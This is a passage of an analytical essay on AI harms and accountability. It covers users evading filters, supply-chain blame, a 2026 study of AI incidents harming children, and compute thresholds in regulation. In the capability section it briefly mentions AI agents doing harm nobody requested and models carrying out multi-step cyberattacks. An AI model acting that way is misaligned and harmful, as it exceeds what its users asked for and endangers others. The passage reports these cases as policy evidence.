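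When the type of harm is unknown, it makes sense to consider how quickly it would happen and whether anyone could undo it. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that prevention is more valuable for harms that are fast or irreversible, while responding afterwards allows people to learn what the problem is. A fake nude that has spread through a school is almost impossible to recall, so safeguards need to be in place at launch. An employer can correct a bad rota within weeks, but its staff suffer the effects until then. Curl and Rozenshtein also warn that people who each lose a small amount may not find it worth suing.

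### Blocked users who go elsewhere

Someone who is refused a fake nude on one site can try another. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that rules that bind only established companies may shift activity to less scrupulous providers where new companies can easily enter the market. Nudify operators already move between domains, and hackers can buy access to commercial models from illegal resellers.

These examples show that alternatives exist, but not how many blocked users turn to them. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 people and 600 of them get what they want elsewhere. The filter has prevented 400 harms, which is worthwhile, but a developer that counted refusals would report 1,000. The share who go elsewhere is probably higher among professional hackers than among pupils acting on impulse. Researchers might be able to estimate this share for nudify sites by comparing California, where several closed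 after San Francisco's lawsuit, with states where the same sites stayed open.

This problem affects penalties less if they apply whichever tool the user chooses. Curl and Rozenshtein cite research showing that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity, and suggest that spending money on detection may achieve more than raising fines. A pupil who expects the school to find out has a reason to avoid all nudify sites.

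People seldom try to get around measures against integration harm, because nobody wants the harm. An employer that gives up one scheduling tool may buy another with the same flaw, but a rule requiring two weeks' notice of shifts would cover both. Hoffmann's distinction is useful here because it separates out the cases where somebody does want the harm. In those cases, we should expect that person to look for a way around the measure, and we should judge the measure by the harm that remains.

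### Supply chains and shifting the blame

Labels can also give companies a way to avoid responsibility. When someone makes a fake nude, the developer of the image model can call it misuse, the app maker can blame the customer who ticked the consent box, and the host can say it only provides storage. The vendor of a scheduling tool can say the employer chose the settings, and the employer can say it bought a standard product.

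This is a version of the "many hands" problem, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that the problem has worsened because companies now assemble AI products from services that other companies continue to control. Each company can see its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps one step further, but little beyond that. They call this limit the "accountability horizon".

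The horizon makes impact assessments harder. A model's developer may not know that a customer uses it to screen job applicants, and the customer can't inspect how it was trained. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody knows enough about both the training and the use to assess the risk reliably. If so, the main remedy for integration harm depends on information that the deployer may not have.

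They also criticised the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, because a customer that put a general service to a new use could become responsible for training and testing it could not change. Article 25 of the amended Act partly addresses this by usually requiring the original developer to help the new provider. The horizon is a smaller problem in a case like ShotSpotter, because the city needed to know how long an alert takes to answer, not how the software recognises a gunshot.

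Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Most acknowledged that AI could do harm but thought that preventing it was somebody else's job. One, who had assembled a translation demo from existing components, did not take full responsibility for the underlying open-source framework and thought the client who deployed the service was ultimately responsible. Another compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment and learns that a customer has used it to make gun barrels.

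Widder and Nafus blame their interviewees' attitudes on a way of working in which each engineer builds one module and is supposed to ignore the rest. They did not think the interviewees were making excuses. Some engineers did act when they could see the effects. One watched a client's videos of garment workers, who worked from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the client's "object tracking" would record their breaks. Her team gave the project a low priority until the client went away. The sample is small and the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, so we can't infer how common these attitudes are. But the study is good evidence that engineers can know about a harm without feeling responsible for it.

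*No One to Blame* (2026) lists nine kinds of condition under which accountability for AI cannot be achieved, including supply chains that cross several organisations. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule, since the Key Largo jury divided responsibility between a carmaker and a driver. But the jury had company records, and outsiders often don't know which companies are involved. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the evidence on how organisations in the supply chain depend on each other as relatively underdeveloped.

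Responsibility is best divided among the parties involved, rather than assigned to one of them on the basis of the label. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) would divide it according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Under that approach, calling a fake nude "misuse" of an image model would not rule out responsibility for the model's developer, who might have known about the problem for months and had a simple way to block it.

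It also helps to specify what each party should do. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman et al., 2025) distinguishes four responses to harm in AI supply chains. Recourse stops the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention reduces it before it happens. In Arkansas, the state agency could have stopped using the algorithm and restored people's care hours, the vendor could have corrected the calculation and tested it earlier, and either could have paid compensation. Arguing about which of them was solely responsible would have delayed these responses.

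### Incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger set of cases to connect failures with the parties who could act on them. It covers 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. Two annotators coded each incident for the harm and for the main failure, defined as the one closest to the harm. The codebook arranges failures by stage, from design to use, and the study reports totals for four groups.

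| Group of failures | Incidents | Who can act, according to the study |
|---|---|---|
| Human, organisational and deployment failures | 779 (59%) | Product makers, deploying institutions and those who set the rules |
| Misuse or abuse | 297 (22%) | Platforms, through the controls they place on users |
| Model behaviour or technical failure | 196 (15%) | Developers |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 (4%) | Developers and deployers together |

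The most common failure, with 398 incidents, was "violation of contextual norms", in which someone had deployed a system where it broke expectations about safety or age. For example, Snapchat's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing models is necessary but not enough to anticipate most of the documented harm. Hoffmann likewise thinks that technical fixes alone will fall short.

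Three of the incidents the researchers examine closely had quite different remedies. In one, pupils in the southern Spanish town of Almendralejo made fake nudes of their classmates. In another, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a character on Character.AI. No single message in that conversation needed to break a safety rule, so checks on individual messages could have missed the danger. The remedies the researchers suggest include assessing whole conversations, letting guardians see what is happening, and passing signs of self-harm to someone who can help.

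In the third case, a weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a pupil. The researchers regard the model's error as ordinary and attribute the severity of the incident to how the school and police responded. A better model would make such errors less often, but the school could make them much less dangerous by changing the response.

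The Spanish case shows that the label given to a harm doesn't always point to the right remedy. Jiao and colleagues code it as malicious use, a category they assign to platforms and their controls on users. But they say such controls can't address this case, because the girls never used the app, and they recommend consent checks and limits on what the software will generate. They reached these sensible remedies by examining how the harm happened, not from their category. Hoffmann's label, harm by design, leads more directly to the app's maker.

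The numbers are also less certain than they look in the table. The annotators agreed only moderately on the main failure, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67 (this statistic corrects for chance agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement). They found it especially hard to separate breaches of contextual norms from breaches of regulation, and malicious use from improper use. Recording one failure per incident also hides any others. Finally, 86% of the incidents came from the OECD's monitor of news reports, which is likely to miss slow harms such as emotional dependence.

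The study's five recommendations are layered, so that no single party has to catch everything:

- Companies should turn off risky features for minors by default, such as intimate role-play, voice cloning and realistic editing of photographs of real people, and should not rely on children to state their own age.
- Systems that make or alter images of real people should verify consent and support fast removal across platforms.
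- Schools, youth transport services and similar institutions should assess a system for risks specific to children before using it.
- Developers of general models should test for and disclose broad risks, while deployers handle age checks, design limits and emergencies.
- Companies should have to report incidents, including the child's age band and whether the child used the system or only appeared in its output.

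The case for layers is strongest for sexualisation and sexual exploitation, which account for 447 incidents. Malicious use was the main failure in only 100 of these, so controls on misuse alone would probably miss most of them, even allowing for some coding errors. The proposed split between developers and deployers has much weaker support. The researchers did not record who developed or deployed each system, so their data can't be used to test whether each kind of harm begins with a different party. They say this recommendation comes from other people's work on governance.

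### Capability and computing power

Hoffmann also concludes from the incidents she examined that the risk of harm has so far correlated "only weakly" with a model's capabilities. She criticises policies that predict harm from capability, which they usually measure by the computing power used in training. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 applies to models above 10^26.

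Her examples show that simple systems can do serious harm. The Arkansas algorithm, which cut disabled people's care, would have fallen far below both thresholds, as would the Starbucks scheduling tool and ShotSpotter. A government that regulated only the largest models would miss all three. That is enough to support her main recommendation to pay more attention to how organisations design, test and use AI.

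The claim about correlation needs more evidence. To calculate a correlation, she would need a measure of capability and a measure of harm for each system, and she reports neither. The AI Incident Database often doesn't identify the model involved, and it leaves out systems that have harmed nobody, so there is nothing to compare the harmful ones with.

Incident counts also don't account for how often people use a system. Suppose a simple tool causes 100 incidents in a billion uses, and an advanced one causes 20 in ten million. The simple tool causes five times as many incidents in total, but the advanced one causes 20 times as many per use. Severity can change the comparison again, because a database may count an offensive picture and a fatal crash as one incident each.

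Rules based on computing power are mostly meant for rare and extreme harm, such as a model that helps someone start an epidemic. An incident database provides very little evidence about that risk before the first case. The AI Act combines thresholds with rules for high-risk uses, which apply to small systems as well as large ones. Hoffmann's criticism is fair for a policy that has only a threshold, but much less so for one that uses a threshold for extreme risks and other rules for everyday ones.

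The AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 weaken her claim about capability, at least for misuse. Attackers could work faster and far more often because models had become good enough to carry out many steps of an attack by themselves. Capability may also matter when an agent does harm that nobody requested, since the main limits on GPT-5.5 in AISI's hacking exercises were practical obstacles.

The same attacks strengthen her criticism of computing power as a measure, because many of the attackers used cheap open models, which are unlikely to be the ones that took the most computing power to train. Curl and Rozenshtein identify this weakness in rules that restrict chips. A fixed threshold will miss dangerous models if better algorithms reduce the computing power they need, or if models behind the frontier become able to do serious harm. They suggest that restrictions may even speed up these gains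 in efficiency, since the efficiency of the Chinese developer DeepSeek may be partly an unintended result of limits on China's access to chips.

The main practical advantage of computing power is that a developer can estimate it before training a model, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. This makes it a reasonable way to decide which models need early testing for dangerous abilities. It does not reliably show that a model is safe, so regulators should be able to add a smaller model to the list when tests or incidents show that it needs the same attention.

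The relationship between capability and harm probably also differs by mechanism. Better models make phishing emails and fake nudes more convincing, but they should reduce some AI failures and may make almost no difference to integration harm. A single correlation across all mechanisms could be weak because strong effects in opposite directions cancel out. To test this, researchers would need incident rates per million uses, separated by mechanism and severity, which would require developers to publish how much people use each system.
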